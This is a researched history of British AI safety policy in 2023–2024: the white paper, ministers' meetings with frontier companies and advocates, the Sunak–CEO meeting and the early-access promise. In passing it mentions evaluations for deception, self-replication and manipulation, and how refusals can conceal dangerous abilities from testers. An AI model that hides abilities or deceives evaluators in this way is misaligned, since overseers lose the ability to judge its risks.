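# Frontier AI companies and independent safety advocates in early UK AI safety policy

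## Britain's AI policy in early 2023 and the people who tried to shape it

In 2023 the British government under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak began to treat advanced artificial intelligence as a possible source of extreme risk. It set up a team to test the most capable AI models, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and chose not to pass a new law. Frontier companies, which develop the most capable models (chiefly Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), had direct access to Downing Street during this period. Independent safety advocates often did too. These are researchers and nonprofits outside the companies who press governments to act on severe risks from advanced AI, the gravest being existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Companies and advocates frequently agreed with each other, so it is hard to tell which of them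 influenced policy, if either did.

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation from the Centre for the Governance of AI, dates concern about catastrophic risk from AI to around 2012, when London's DeepMind was starting to impress people, though regulatory debate at the time was mostly about bias and discrimination. By 2022 ministers had settled on a "pro-innovation" strategy. Existing regulators would lightly oversee how AI was used, and nobody would regulate the underlying technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, after the government had asked for views on the strategy but before it published the full proposal.

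### The white paper of March 2023

The UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) was a white paper, a statement of government plans that often precedes legislation. It was published on 29 March under the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and proposed no new law at first. There would be no dedicated AI regulator, and existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning a way to challenge an AI decision and have it put right. Central government teams would look out for risks that fell between the existing regulators.

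The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to legislate to make regulators have "due regard" to them when Parliament had time, but kept the option of not doing so if the principles worked well without a legal duty. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, later wrote that the government had undercut its own plan by refusing regulators new statutory powers.

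Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, were hard to fit into a regime that regulated AI by its uses, because other firms can adapt them to thousands of tasks. The government conceded that large language models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, but it still called specific action on them "premature". It proposed monitoring instead. One idea was to track the computing power used to train a model, possibly with a legal duty to report models over a certain size, and the government asked respondents for their views on measuring compute in this way.

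The white paper briefly mentioned existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). In a box on the proposed central risk team, the government gave them as an example of the "high impact but low probability" risks to monitor. The white paper appeared eight weeks before Sunak met the heads of the three companies in Downing Street on 24 May, so that meeting cannot have introduced the idea to Whitehall or led to the original decision to do without a law. Earlier private contacts might help explain either.

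The consultation stayed open until 21 June, by which time the white paper looked dated. The University of Bristol Law School Blog (2023) pointed out that the government had meanwhile launched a £100 million Taskforce, appointed its chair and announced a global summit, though it had not abandoned the white paper. Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation, declined in its June 2023 reply to go through the text line by line. It wrote that events and the Prime Minister's own more cautious statements had overtaken the paper, and it wanted regulation to start from the precautionary principle.

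### The companies

Of the three companies, Google DeepMind has the closest ties to Britain. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London, Google bought it in 2014 for about £400 million, and in April 2023 Google merged it with its other main AI laboratory. Its importance to British science probably explains much of the attention it received from ministers. Without DeepMind, Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers falls from 7.2 to 1.9 per cent, according to *Financial Times* figures repeated by the AI Now Institute. OpenAI, run by Sam Altman, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff and run by Dario Amodei, are both San Francisco companies.

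Their public positions that spring were fairly general. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to have independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit the growth of computing power. After the Downing Street meeting, the three chief executives issued a joint statement with Sunak, published as the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). It mentions "voluntary actions" that the laboratories were considering and a promise to work with the Taskforce. Since the statement reflects what both sides were happy to publish, it is a poor guide to what anyone asked for in the meeting.

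Officials reported in the white paper that industry as a whole strongly supported starting with non-statutory measures, although some businesses wanted the government to go further. The officials did not break the replies down by company, so the summary does not show what DeepMind or OpenAI wanted.

### The safety advocates

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits and liability for harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) covered the letter on the day of the white paper, alongside Britain's very different promise to avoid "heavy-handed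 legislation".

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, sought a statement that nearly everyone could sign. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, presented a single sentence placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, but Meta's leaders did not. The sentence contains no policy request, so a signature is evidence of shared concern but little evidence of what the signatory wanted Britain to do.

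For British policy in particular, the fullest requests came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that CMS Law-Now's *A roadmap to a resilient AI ecosystem* (2023) describes as independent. Its reply to the white paper, Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), was friendly in tone and asked for three things:

- technical standards and guidelines "required of all" developers, deployers and users of foundation models, plus groundwork for regulating the most advanced ones;
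- a voluntary pilot in which leading laboratories would share information with the government about their models' capabilities and their use of computing power;
- a central risk team run on established risk-management practice.

The pilot shows that advocates for regulation were also asking for voluntary cooperation with the companies, to give officials the knowledge they would need to regulate well. A later voluntary arrangement therefore does not necessarily mean that the companies got their way.

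Two other organisations relied less on public demands. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of the University of Oxford, researches how governments and developers should manage advanced AI. The Alignment Research Center, a Californian nonprofit, had a team that tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it in March 2023, which provided a working example of pre-deployment testing before any government had tried it. That team later became METR, which CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes as a specialist in testing for autonomous replication (whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help).

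### The present-harms groups and others

Unions, rights groups and many academic researchers wanted policy to put existing harms first, such as bias, surveillance and job loss. According to the white paper, a number of respondents to the 2022 call for views asked for something these groups wanted, an explicit reference to human rights. The government declined, on the ground that regulators must follow existing law anyway.

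The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute in London, is close to this group but does not fully belong to it. Its *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) makes 18 recommendations to the government and the new Taskforce, aimed at strengthening the white paper's framework.

Organisations outside these groups also made recommendations. The government's own AI Council, a committee of outside experts, called in December 2022 for rapid action on the policy implications of foundation models. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, proposed a national laboratory to test and understand AI, with the placeholder name Sentinel. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, describes the laboratory as the future "brain" of both a British and an international regulator.

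### The people in government

The new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was formally responsible for AI, but in practice several bodies were competing for the role. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a *New Statesman* investigation based on dozens of mostly anonymous interviews, lists the department and its Office for AI, the Government Digital Service, the AI Council and several more, none with clear authority over the rest. One source told Dunn that many of the department's civil servants spent months with "no office, no email addresses, no kit".

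That let a few advisers close to the Prime Minister influence policy. Henry de Zoete, a former Vote Leave campaigner who had worked in Silicon Valley, came to No 10 in 2022. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur, advised Sunak on AI. James Phillips, a neuroscientist, had arrived in 2020. When he tried to warn a group of MPs in 2021 that AI models could reflect someone else's politics, they asked him what AI was.

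Accounts differ on who filled the gap in knowledge. According to the AI Now Institute essay, weak central institutions leave government technology strategy dependent on industry expertise, among other things. One of Dunn's sources made nearly the opposite complaint, that the advisory system was full of professors and vice-chancellors and had too few people who had worked in technology companies. Both could be true of different parts of government. Either way, a government this short of technical staff was going to rely on outsiders.

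### Timeline, March 2023 to July 2024

- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes its pause letter.
- 29 March 2023: the government publishes the AI white paper.
- 24 April 2023: the government announces £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce.
- 24 May 2023: Sunak meets Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety releases its statement on extinction risk.
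- 12 June 2023: Sunak announces that the three companies will give Britain early or priority access to their models.
- 21 June 2023: the white paper consultation closes.
- 26 October 2023: Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute.
- 1–2 November 2023: Bletchley Park hosts the AI Safety Summit, where Sunak announces early government access to models, with "light" details according to Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*.
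- November 2023: the Taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines as "not a regulator".
- February 2024: the government answers the consultation and keeps to its plan of no immediate AI law.
- May 2024: sixteen companies make safety commitments at the Seoul summit.
- 4 July 2024: Labour wins the general election and Keir Starmer replaces Sunak.

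The Labour government kept the institute its predecessor had created, but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa interprets the renaming as part of a turn away from safety in the broad sense.

### Access, requests and results

For each decision on that list, it helps to ask who had access to the people deciding, who had asked for what beforehand, and who got what they asked for. The timing of the requests matters because almost anyone can claim afterwards to have wanted whatever happened.

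The UK Government consulted widely for the white paper. It counted more than 130 responses to its 2022 call for views, from start-ups, "Big Tech", researchers, unions and others, and officials met 39 stakeholders. The white paper adopted the non-statutory start that industry had asked for, but its principles did not name human rights, although others had wanted them to. Safety advocates' work appeared in footnotes. Officials cited the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's 2022 evidence in the passage on computing power, and elsewhere cited Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark's proposal for government monitoring of AI. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. These footnotes show that someone in the department had found the work, but little more. Industry's success is also weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because ministers already favoured light regulation and might well have chosen it unprompted.

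Access alone is even weaker evidence of influence. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, had protested that the focus on safety was "putting people off AI". Clegg evidently got a hearing, but Sunak held his safety summit anyway. This is one anonymous recollection, though it is consistent with Meta's absence from the extinction statement. Some meetings involved no visible request. Two days after the Downing Street meeting, Sunak met Sundar Pichai, head of Google's parent company Alphabet. The UK Government's official account, *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023), is about opportunities for growth in the industry.

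The Taskforce came before Sunak's 2023 meeting with the three company heads, though the meeting may have changed its purpose. The white paper had mentioned the Taskforce in March, and the UK Government's statement from the day of the meeting refers to it as already having £100 million. Even so, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute's origin to that meeting.

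The government also had its own ambitions. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Gill (2023) suggested that Sunak might have seen global leadership on AI as his best chance of a legacy. Gill also took him at his word that the subject mattered. A prime minister with such motives may invite company executives in because he has already decided to act.

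Ideally, one would measure a group's counterfactual influence, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. Political scientists have formal methods for estimating this, but for 2023 the best available evidence is usually requests and decisions with known dates. This evidence favours groups that leave a paper trail. There is almost no record when an adviser privately reads a think tank's report or a company quietly persuades officials not to raise a subject.

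## The Downing Street briefings and the meeting of 24 May 2023

### Early alarm inside No 10

Some of Downing Street's advisers were worried about advanced AI before the companies' chief executives came to discuss it. James Phillips, the neuroscientist who joined No 10 in 2020, recalled in The Spectator's *Mind games* (2023) that his team often spoke to AI researchers at technology companies and grew more concerned over time. The researchers thought they were much closer to superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) than anyone admitted publicly. Some were frightened because their systems did things they could neither understand nor predict.

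Phillips does not date these conversations or describe a prime minister hearing about them. His account does suggest that company staff were alarming officials outside any formal lobbying, and perhaps against their employers' wishes. He criticised the companies, writing that they disliked proper outside regulation and preferred to test their models with partners they had picked. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry in effect writes its own rules. He wanted an independent body to assess the risks of each new generation of models before release, and suggested a cap on the computing power used in training. His article appeared days before the Bletchley summit, when he was arguing for these policies, so hindsight may have affected his memory.

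### The company briefings of early 2023

Henry de Zoete, who had worked in Silicon Valley with Sam Altman, was thrilled by AI's potential but concerned by its power, according to Dunn. When he arrived in No 10, he told Simon Case, the cabinet secretary and head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently visited the White House to warn that they did not fully understand what their models were doing or what risk the models might pose. De Zoete then arranged for the British government to have the same briefing.

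In this account, the adviser invited the companies in, but he had a reason to do so only because they were already giving the warning elsewhere. He also already knew Altman.

Dunn does not date the briefing or name the people who heard it. Records from the Cabinet Office (2023) for January to March show no meeting between its ministers and either company, and no minister at No 10 or the science department listed a meeting with Anthropic before 27 April. Either the executives briefed officials and advisers, or a minister attended and nobody published a record of the meeting.

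Dunn writes that Altman met Sunak in early 2023 and played him a convincing deepfake of the Prime Minister's voice. The UK government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, January to March 2023* (2023) lists one meeting with OpenAI, on 13 February, which is probably the one Dunn describes. Its listed purpose was to discuss uses of AI in public services and to see a multimodal large language model, one that works with images or sound as well as text. OpenAI released GPT-4 the following month.

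The entry does not mention risk. Altman may have been promoting his product, giving a warning or both, since a demonstration that fakes the Prime Minister's voice is impressive as well as frightening. Sunak had spent time in Silicon Valley and, according to Dunn, understood both the technology and the public's unease about it better than most people in Westminster.

DeepMind met ministers more often than OpenAI did. The DCMS (2023) return, published by the culture department but also covering the new science department's ministers, shows that Michelle Donelan met DeepMind on 1 March and visited it on 27 March, two days before she published the white paper. Sunak met DeepMind on its own on 24 April. The UK government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2023* (2023) lists the subject as the "opportunities and risks" of frontier AI and Britain's role in developing it. Dunn reports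 that Demis Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, and this is the most likely occasion, although the entry does not name him. The government announced the Taskforce's £100 million on the same day as the meeting, so the meeting probably came too late to prompt the funding.

### The public warnings and Geoffrey Hinton's visits

By then the argument was also public. Altman did not sign the pause letter of 22 March, and Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) quotes his complaint that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". So he was willing to discuss extreme risk with governments, but not to support the main remedy that safety advocates were proposing that month.

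Geoffrey Hinton was harder to dismiss as a campaigner or a salesman. He is one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, and he left Google that spring to speak more freely about the dangers. Kahn (2023) reported in *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* that GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 had changed his mind. He now thought people might stumble into building a dangerous superintelligence at any time in the next two decades.

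According to a return from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2023), Hinton met two ministers on 10 May, presumably together. They were Chloe Smith, who was standing in for Donelan as technology secretary, and Jonathan Berry, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI. On 18 May he met Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister.

Dunn's account of the Burghart meeting comes from someone who was there. Officials had been worrying about what one of them called a "Terminator 2 scenario", with chatbots running amok and launching nuclear weapons. Hinton took that seriously too, but he was more worried about what a superintelligence on Twitter might persuade people to do. He pointed out that Donald Trump had sent a crowd of thousands to the Capitol in January 2021 "just from tweeting", and that nobody considered Trump superintelligent.

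Dunn places this conversation shortly after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The Cabinet Office (2023) dates it to 18 May 2023, gives its purpose as "Discuss AI risks", and lists no earlier meeting between the two men. If Dunn is right, Hinton, an outside scientist, was one of the first people to alarm a minister about AI. But by the published dates, OpenAI reached Sunak almost three months before Hinton reached anyone in government.

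Smith sat in on Sunak's meeting with the chief executives on 24 May, so at least one person on the government's side had heard Hinton two weeks earlier.

Kahn describes a tense week around that meeting. Students picketed Altman's talk at University College London. They wanted OpenAI to stop pursuing artificial general intelligence until scientists knew how to make it safe, and pointed out that Altman himself had said the worst case could be "lights out for all of us". Protesters had also recently gathered outside DeepMind's offices. Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI Act, but withdrew the threat within days. Ministers hoping to attract AI companies would have noticed the threat, although it was not directed at Britain, which had no such law and had just proposed not to write one.

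Experts disagreed widely about the risk. Kahn cites a 2022 survey of researchers in which about half gave more than a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, which could include human extinction, and a quarter put the chance at zero.

On 25 May, the day after the Downing Street meeting, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several nonprofits published a joint proposal for testing AI models for extreme risks. It covered nine dangerous abilities, including cyberattacks, manipulation and self-replication. Company staff would run their own tests, outside experts would test each model before release, and a regulator would see the results. A paper with so many institutions behind it must have been in preparation well before Sunak's meeting, so company researchers and safety advocates already had a shared plan by then.

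### Two accounts of the meeting

The official account of the 24 May meeting is a joint statement by Sunak, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei. According to the UK Government, they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The statement also covers the companies' "voluntary actions", their promise to work with the Taskforce, and possible international collaboration on safety and regulation. Sunak defended the white paper's approach as deliberately "agile", and the statement contains no proposal for a new British law.

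The statement does not identify who brought up existential threats, but TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak did, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting. After photographs in his office, the visitors sat across the cabinet table from him and his officials and had a polite conversation about what AI could do for the British economy. Sunak then surprised them by saying he wanted to talk about the risks, and asked why they had signed a declaration that he found worrying. He went on to invite them to the summit planned for the autumn and to secure a promise of early access to their models.

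The joint statement omits both the invitation and the promise. It evidently leaves out important business, so its omission of who raised the risks is unremarkable.

TIME's version is also weak because it appeared twenty months later and flatters Sunak, portraying him as a worried leader pressing three powerful executives. The magazine does not reveal whether its sources came from the government or the companies, and a former official would have an obvious reason to remember the meeting this way.

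The companies' reported surprise is the least convincing detail. Sunak's meeting record describes the event as a roundtable on "the risks and opportunities" of frontier AI. Officials publish these descriptions afterwards, so the wording does not prove what the invitation said. But Sunak had discussed risks with DeepMind a month earlier, and according to Dunn, OpenAI and Anthropic had asked governments to pay attention to these risks. The companies may have been surprised by how direct Sunak was or how quickly he moved on from economic growth, but hardly by the topic itself.

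The record of Sunak's next AI meeting, with Alphabet's Sundar Pichai on 26 May, is quite different. The UK Government reported that they discussed regulatory "guardrails" and innovation, and did not mention existential risk. Sunak's meeting record also lists Google's investments in Britain. Neither account gives any sign that Sunak was determined to confront the industry about extinction that week.

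### The declaration that did not yet exist in public

The dates in TIME's account are also a problem. TIME says the declaration argued that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war, which matches the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. But the Center for AI Safety dated its press release 30 May, six days after the meeting, and the New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* and Fortune also report the statement as new that day. The meeting's date is equally firm, because the government published the joint statement on 24 May and Sunak's own record gives the same date.

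Sunak is unlikely to have meant the pause letter, the only other comparable document in the news, because he would have had no reason to ask these three visitors why they had signed it. Altman had publicly criticised the letter, and Fortune describes many of the extinction statement's leading signatories, listing Altman first, as not having signed it.

Little in Sunak's published meetings suggests that the question came up in a later conversation. They include no other entry with all three companies in 2023, and his next listed contact with any of them was a dinner on 12 June for about thirty guests, including someone from Google DeepMind. The November summit doesn't fit either, because TIME's sources place the question in the same meeting as the invitation to that summit.

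A more plausible explanation is that Sunak knew about the statement before the public did. More than 350 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety released it, and collecting that many signatures from executives and researchers probably took longer than six days. The chief executives may well have signed before the meeting. One of them, or a friendly signatory, could have shown the text to de Zoete or another adviser, but no published account describes this.

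The remaining possibility is faulty memory. Sunak may have asked his guests why they were building something they described as so dangerous, and Altman had given him ample reason to ask. The extinction statement was widely reported in newspapers a week later, and a witness trying to recall the conversation in 2024 could easily have misremembered it as part of what was said.

Faulty memory is slightly more likely because it requires fewer unrecorded events. It would weaken confidence in the details, but not in the main claim that Sunak pressed the companies about risk. An early copy would mean that Downing Street was in private contact with people organising or signing an advocacy group's campaign. A dated email to the signatories or a minute of the meeting could settle the matter.

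### Whom ministers met in 2023

Ministers have to publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations, which make a rough count possible. The count below covers Sunak and the science department's ministers for all of 2023, and Cabinet Office ministers from January to September. It includes only meetings with one or more of the three companies and no other outside organisation.

| Date in 2023 | Minister | Company | Listed subject |
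|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | Sunak | OpenAI | AI in public services, model demonstration |
| 1 March | Donelan | DeepMind | UK technology and AI sectors |
| 27 March | Donelan | DeepMind | Visit |
| 24 April | Sunak | DeepMind | Opportunities and risks of frontier AI |
| 26 April | Donelan | DeepMind | AI |
| 27 April | Donelan | Anthropic | AI |
| 24 May | Sunak | All three | Risks and opportunities of frontier AI |
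| 14 June | Smith | Anthropic | AI |
| 24 August | Donelan | DeepMind | AI |
| 29 August | Donelan | Anthropic | AI |
| 27 September | Dowden | Anthropic | AI and AI risks |
| 9 October | Donelan | DeepMind | AI Safety Summit |
| 9 October | Donelan | OpenAI | AI Safety Summit |

The total is thirteen meetings, six of them before 24 May. (Oliver Dowden was the deputy prime minister.) The companies also attended several larger events, and Sunak met Google or its parent company separately in May and July.

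In the same records, ministers met safety nonprofits only alongside other organisations, and only after Sunak had met the chief executives. On 29 August, the day she also met Anthropic, Donelan held a roundtable with eight organisations, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. DSIT also lists the Centre for Long-Term Resilience at a biosecurity council in September, alongside DeepMind and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, was one of more than a hundred organisations at an October roundtable recorded by DSIT (2024).

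Individual researchers had more success than institutions in getting meetings with ministers. Besides Hinton, Donelan met Jade Leung, later the AI Safety Institute's chief technology officer, in September. On 17 October she met Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks who had signed the extinction statement. Fame seems to have helped scientists get meetings that think tanks did not.

Sunak's autumn diary suggests that wealth and political standing also helped. His listed discussions of AI safety in the second half of the year were with the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, on 6 September, with Schmidt Futures and the investment firm Citadel on 30 October, and with Elon Musk's companies on 2 November. The UK government lists them in *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, July to September 2023* and *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, October to December 2023* (2024). None of these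 organisations is a safety nonprofit or one of the frontier companies at the centre of the May meeting.

Groups concerned with present harms had a mixed experience. The Ada Lovelace Institute got its own meeting with Donelan on 28 March, one day before the white paper appeared and surely too late to change it. In June, Connected by Data, which campaigns for public participation in decisions about data, complained in its *Data Policy Digest* (2023) that civil society was "notably absent" from roundtables at No 10 and the science department.

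The complaint was fair about 24 May, and about the roundtable that Smith and Camrose held with fifteen AI firms on 1 June. It was too sweeping about the department as a whole, because Camrose had met eleven organisations together on 13 June, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Trades Union Congress. However, a shared roundtable with a minister was a poor substitute for an hour in the cabinet room.

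### What the lists leave out

DSIT publishes its ministers' outside meetings every quarter, but the lists are sometimes incomplete. Smith's omits the meeting of 24 May, although she attended it according to the joint statement. The entries are also short, and a description such as "To discuss AI" does not show whether the visitors warned about extinction or asked for cheaper electricity.

The briefing papers behind such entries seldom become public. When asked under the Freedom of Information Act about the meetings of Peter Kyle, a later technology secretary, DSIT (2025) released only part of the information.

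The gap is much larger for special advisers, whose meetings departments publish only when they are with senior media figures. The Department for Transport described its list for spring 2023 this way, and the form used by DSIT (2024) has a column for the "Senior media figure" but none for companies or charities. An adviser like de Zoete could therefore talk to a company or a safety researcher every day without the conversations appearing in the published records.

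Most civil servants' meetings are not published either. DSIT (2023) published the meetings of its permanent secretaries, its most senior officials, for the summer of 2023. By early 2024 the equivalent list (DSIT, 2024) covered "senior officials", which still excludes the people who draft most policy.

A prime minister can hold meetings without any official record of what was said. Byline Times' *Sunak’s Private Meetings With Murdochs and Right-Wing Editors Were Purely ‘Social’* (2024) reported that Sunak met newspaper owners and editors with no civil servants present and no minutes, though the meetings appear in his transparency returns. There is no evidence that he met AI executives on the same terms, but the rules did not prevent it.

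Britain's statutory lobbying register adds almost nothing to the record of these contacts because it covers only consultant lobbyists, who contact ministers or permanent secretaries on behalf of paying clients. Altman did not have to register to speak for OpenAI, nor did companies' in-house policy staff or think tank researchers speaking for themselves.

The thirteen-to-nothing count therefore reliably indicates how ministers spent their time, but it is a poor measure of influence. De Zoete's briefing, which may have been the most important contact of the period, appears in no published list. Safety nonprofits could have had similar conversations. They also had fewer reasons than DeepMind to meet a minister in person, because DeepMind, as a major British employer, had investment and research to discuss as well as safety.

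### Who put the risk on the agenda

On one reading, the companies prompted the government's concern about AI safety. They warned the White House and then Whitehall, Altman startled Sunak with his own voice, and Hassabis briefed him on existential threats. Even Phillips learned to worry from company researchers. Kahn reports that some AI experts suspected such warnings were a cynical ploy to make products look powerful and distract regulators from existing harms.

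The order of events is stronger evidence of the companies' part in this than of the motive attributed to them. OpenAI reached Sunak before Hinton reached any minister. But frightening a prime minister is a risky way to secure light regulation, especially when his government had already planned to regulate lightly. A company that wanted only light regulation could have talked about growth, as Google did on 26 May, or complained about the alarm, as Meta's Nick Clegg did.

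In the rival reading, the credit belongs to officials and outside scientists, who took the danger seriously and then questioned the companies about it. The white paper had mentioned existential risk in March. De Zoete sought out the briefing, Hinton met three ministers in eight days, and, if TIME's sources are right, Sunak himself changed the subject from growth to danger. Nearly all the direct testimony for this reading comes from people who worked in government or spoke anonymously, and Sunak has since taken advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic. The exception is Hinton's visits, which officials recorded at the time.

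The two readings mostly describe different stages of the same process. Company executives and researchers supplied much of the information. They had a credibility that outside campaigners lacked, since it was hard to claim that someone like Altman did not understand GPT-4. Advisers decided that the government should hear the information. Hinton then confirmed the warning, and ministers probably found it easier to believe because he had no product to sell. Sunak drew on the experts' authority when he told a technology conference on 12 June that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us".

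Without the company briefings, Sunak would probably still have heard about extreme risk by the end of May. Phillips's colleagues had been worried for some time, the pause letter was in the news, and Hinton was visiting ministers. But Sunak might have heard about it later and taken it less seriously. The government announced the Taskforce's first £100 million more than two weeks before Hinton arrived, so his visits cannot explain that funding.

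The nonprofits' role is the hardest to judge. None of them appears in ministers' published meetings before 24 May, and there is no evidence that any arranged the briefings. But the Center for AI Safety had written a sentence that all three chief executives were willing to sign. If Sunak had seen it before the meeting, the hardest question he asked the companies that day came from the Center.

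## The June 2023 promise of early access to models

On 12 June 2023, Sunak announced the main result of the Downing Street meeting in a keynote that the government published as *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023). He said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The access would help to build better evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, and help the government understand the technology's opportunities and risks. The promise took up one sentence of the speech, much of which was a pitch to investors about tax, visas and stock market rules.

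According to TIME, Britain was the first country to reach this kind of agreement with the leading developers. The testing body the government later set up depended on the agreement.

### What the phrase left open

The promise of "early or priority access" gave the companies a lot of latitude in how to keep it. Early access suggests that testers see a model before the public does. Priority access could mean only that they get a model already on sale ahead of other customers, when a worrying result would come too late to affect the release. Sunak did not say "before release", although TIME later described the promise that way.

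He also did not say which models the promise covered, how much notice the testers would get, or whether they would receive a copy of the model or just a connection to it. Nor did he say who would see the results, or whether a company would have to do anything about a bad result.

It was also unclear who would do the testing. New Statesman's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* (2023), first published on its sister site Tech Monitor, interpreted the promise as access for British researchers, including those at universities. This was a natural reading because Sunak had just described a partnership between academia, companies and government. Tech Monitor asked all three companies how the access would work. Only Anthropic replied, expressing general support for the Prime Minister's work but giving no details. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI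 and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

The promise was vague because, TIME reports, officials had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the agreement meant. The companies had therefore helped to write the sentence Sunak read out, which committed them to very little.

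Over the following months, the government described the promise in stronger terms. On 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023) called it "deep model access", which would leave government researchers unconstrained in their evaluations. The Taskforce was also arranging computing power for fine-tuning (further training of a model on chosen examples) and interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings). By 30 October, the phrase in the Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023) was "early and deeper access". The Taskforce had been working with the companies since June to "secure" this access, so it presumably did not yet have all of it.

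The companies' own descriptions were more modest. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), a reply to questions from the technology secretary, referred to "structured model access for selected researchers". Structured access usually means that outsiders use a model through a controlled channel without getting a copy. OpenAI (2023) discussed outside testing at length in its statement for the summit but did not mention the June promise. The clearest sign that the promise had led to access came on 5 November, when Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) that the government's technical experts had already been privately testing models from several laboratories, including its own.

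### What a tester can learn from each kind of access

The form of access matters because it determines which questions a tester can answer. The main options were roughly these:

| Kind of access | What a tester can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window or API (a connection that lets software send questions to a model on the company's computers) | Ask thousands of questions, try to get around the safeguards, set the model practical tasks | The model's inner workings; whether a refusal conceals a dangerous ability |
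| Fine-tuning on the company's computers | Train away refusals and bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss | The inner workings; the company may be able to watch |
| Model weights on government hardware | Study the inner workings, fine-tune freely, use classified material, work unobserved | How the company trained the model, unless it explains |
| Company records, such as its own test results and use of computing power | Learn about a model before it is finished | Whether the records are complete and accurate |

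Testing a model through a chat window can show that it is able to plan a cyberattack, but is much less useful for showing that it can't. A model that fails to produce a working plan may have been asked poor questions, or its developer may have trained it to refuse. Someone who later finds a way around the refusals could still get the plan.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of AISI, conceded in TIME that the science of evaluations was too weak to "confidently rule out all risks". Greater confidence would take far more resources, and he thought some of the necessary experiments could be done only inside the companies, at least with the access AISI had when he spoke.

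Having the weights would not have solved this problem immediately. Researchers still understood little about how to interpret a model's inner workings. In June 2023 the technology department employed just one frontier AI researcher, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce. In January 2025 AISI lacked the infrastructure and expertise to look for dangers inside models. In the short run, the weights would mainly have given the government privacy and the freedom to fine-tune the models.

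### The dispute over model weights

In the weeks after Sunak's speech, TIME reports, officials requested full access to the weights anyway, and relations with the companies became strained. The companies considered the request completely unacceptable. The weights were their most valuable intellectual property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. If the companies gave Britain the weights, other governments, including undemocratic ones, could ask for the same.

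OpenAI's statement shows that the request was far from its normal practice. The company shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft, its technology partner, and gave everyone else access through an API.

The companies' security objection was a good one, and safety advocates had reason to share it. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without any of the developer's safeguards, and nobody can take the copy back. The objection also suited the companies commercially, and the published accounts don't show how much each motive mattered.

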